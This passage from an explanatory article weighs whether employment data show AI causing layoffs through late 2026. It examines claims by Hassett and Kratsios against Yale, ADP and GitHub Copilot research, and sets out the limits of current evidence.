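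Low unemployment also cannot show that AI did not cause a particular layoff. If AI replaced 400 people at Marlow and all of them found new jobs within a month, the unemployment rate would barely change, but AI would still have caused the layoff. Even if everyone affected by the 142,393 cuts that employers blamed on AI from January to November were still out of work, they would add less than 0.1 percentage points to the rate, because the national workforce is about 170 million people.

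Unemployment can also stay low while jobs become harder to find. Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, described the country as stuck in a "low hire, low fire" situation, Rainey reported. Most workers keep their jobs, so the unemployment rate stays low, but those who lose one may struggle to find another.

### Was Hassett right?

Kevin Hassett said in May 2026 that there was "no sign in the data" of AI costing anybody their job. That is reasonable if he meant national employment and layoffs. Neither the Yale update nor the ADP records, both more recent than his remark, show widespread displacement.

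Taken literally, however, his statement was too strong. By May, economists had been debating the ADP evidence on young workers for nine months. That evidence was a sign, even if they disagreed about what explained it. The GitHub study has since provided much better evidence that AI reduces junior hiring at some firms. He could reply that a person who was never hired has not lost a job, but reduced hiring still hurts people looking for their first one.

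He would have been on firmer ground saying that the data showed no sign of AI causing layoffs on a national scale.

### The AI in these studies is already old

Much of this research covers AI far weaker than the systems companies were using in late 2026. The GitHub data on hiring end in June 2025, and the data on unemployment claims end in October 2025. The version of Copilot that Raymond and Dillon studied mostly completed lines of code and answered questions in a chat window. Companies now use AI agents that can carry out longer tasks with little help.

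Frank and colleagues note that since 2024, the length of task that leading models can complete with 50% reliability has doubled about every three months. At that rate, it would have grown roughly fiftyfold between June 2025 and November 2026. Most jobs change much more slowly than the models, but a finding that an early coding assistant caused no layoffs is weak evidence about whether agents that can do a programmer's work for hours will cause them.

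The gap matters especially for Kratsios's claim because employers announced most of their AI-attributed cuts in 2026. Even Marc Andreessen, who blames overhiring for the layoffs, thinks AI became good enough to do some of the jobs in December 2025. If he is right about the timing, studies that end before then could not have found the most important effect on jobs.

More recent data partly fill this gap. The ADP records run to June 2026, the research on graduates covers that summer, and the Yale analysis appeared in October. None shows a broad loss of jobs, so better AI had not led to mass unemployment by then, but the shortfall among young workers had kept growing. Companies often take months to reorganize around a new tool, so layoffs caused by the models of late 2026 may not appear in research until 2027.

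### What this means for "would have made anyway"

Employment data make the first part of Kratsios's claim plausible. Technology companies had strong reasons to shrink that were unrelated to AI, and hiring fell sharply even at firms that didn't buy Copilot. Researchers who have found an effect of AI have mostly found it in hiring. But the best evidence on the non-AI pressures comes from 2022 to 2024, and those pressures may explain less about layoffs in 2026.

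Employers blame AI for such a small share of layoffs that ordinary monthly variation in the national figures would hide these cuts. The figures would look much the same whether Kratsios was right about nearly all of them or none, so the lack of a visible rise in layoffs doesn't show that the AI explanations are false.

Testing Kratsios's claim requires company records, including those of any job cuts managers had planned before they bought an AI system. It also requires figures from similar companies without such a system, for comparison. Without this evidence, an investigator could show that AI took over some work but not that the company would otherwise have kept all its workers.

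Researchers rarely have such records. ADP removes firms' names from its data, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't match a layoff to a company's announcement or to its use of AI. Frank and colleagues conclude that settling the dispute will require data that link workers to firms' actual adoption of AI.

GitHub's records come closest, because they identify which firms bought Copilot and when. Raymond and Dillon point out that other AI companies also sell new products through regular contract reviews, so researchers could repeat their method with the AI agents of 2026 and see whether dismissals rise this time. That would estimate the average effect across many firms, but it couldn't show whether a particular company's explanation for its layoffs was true.
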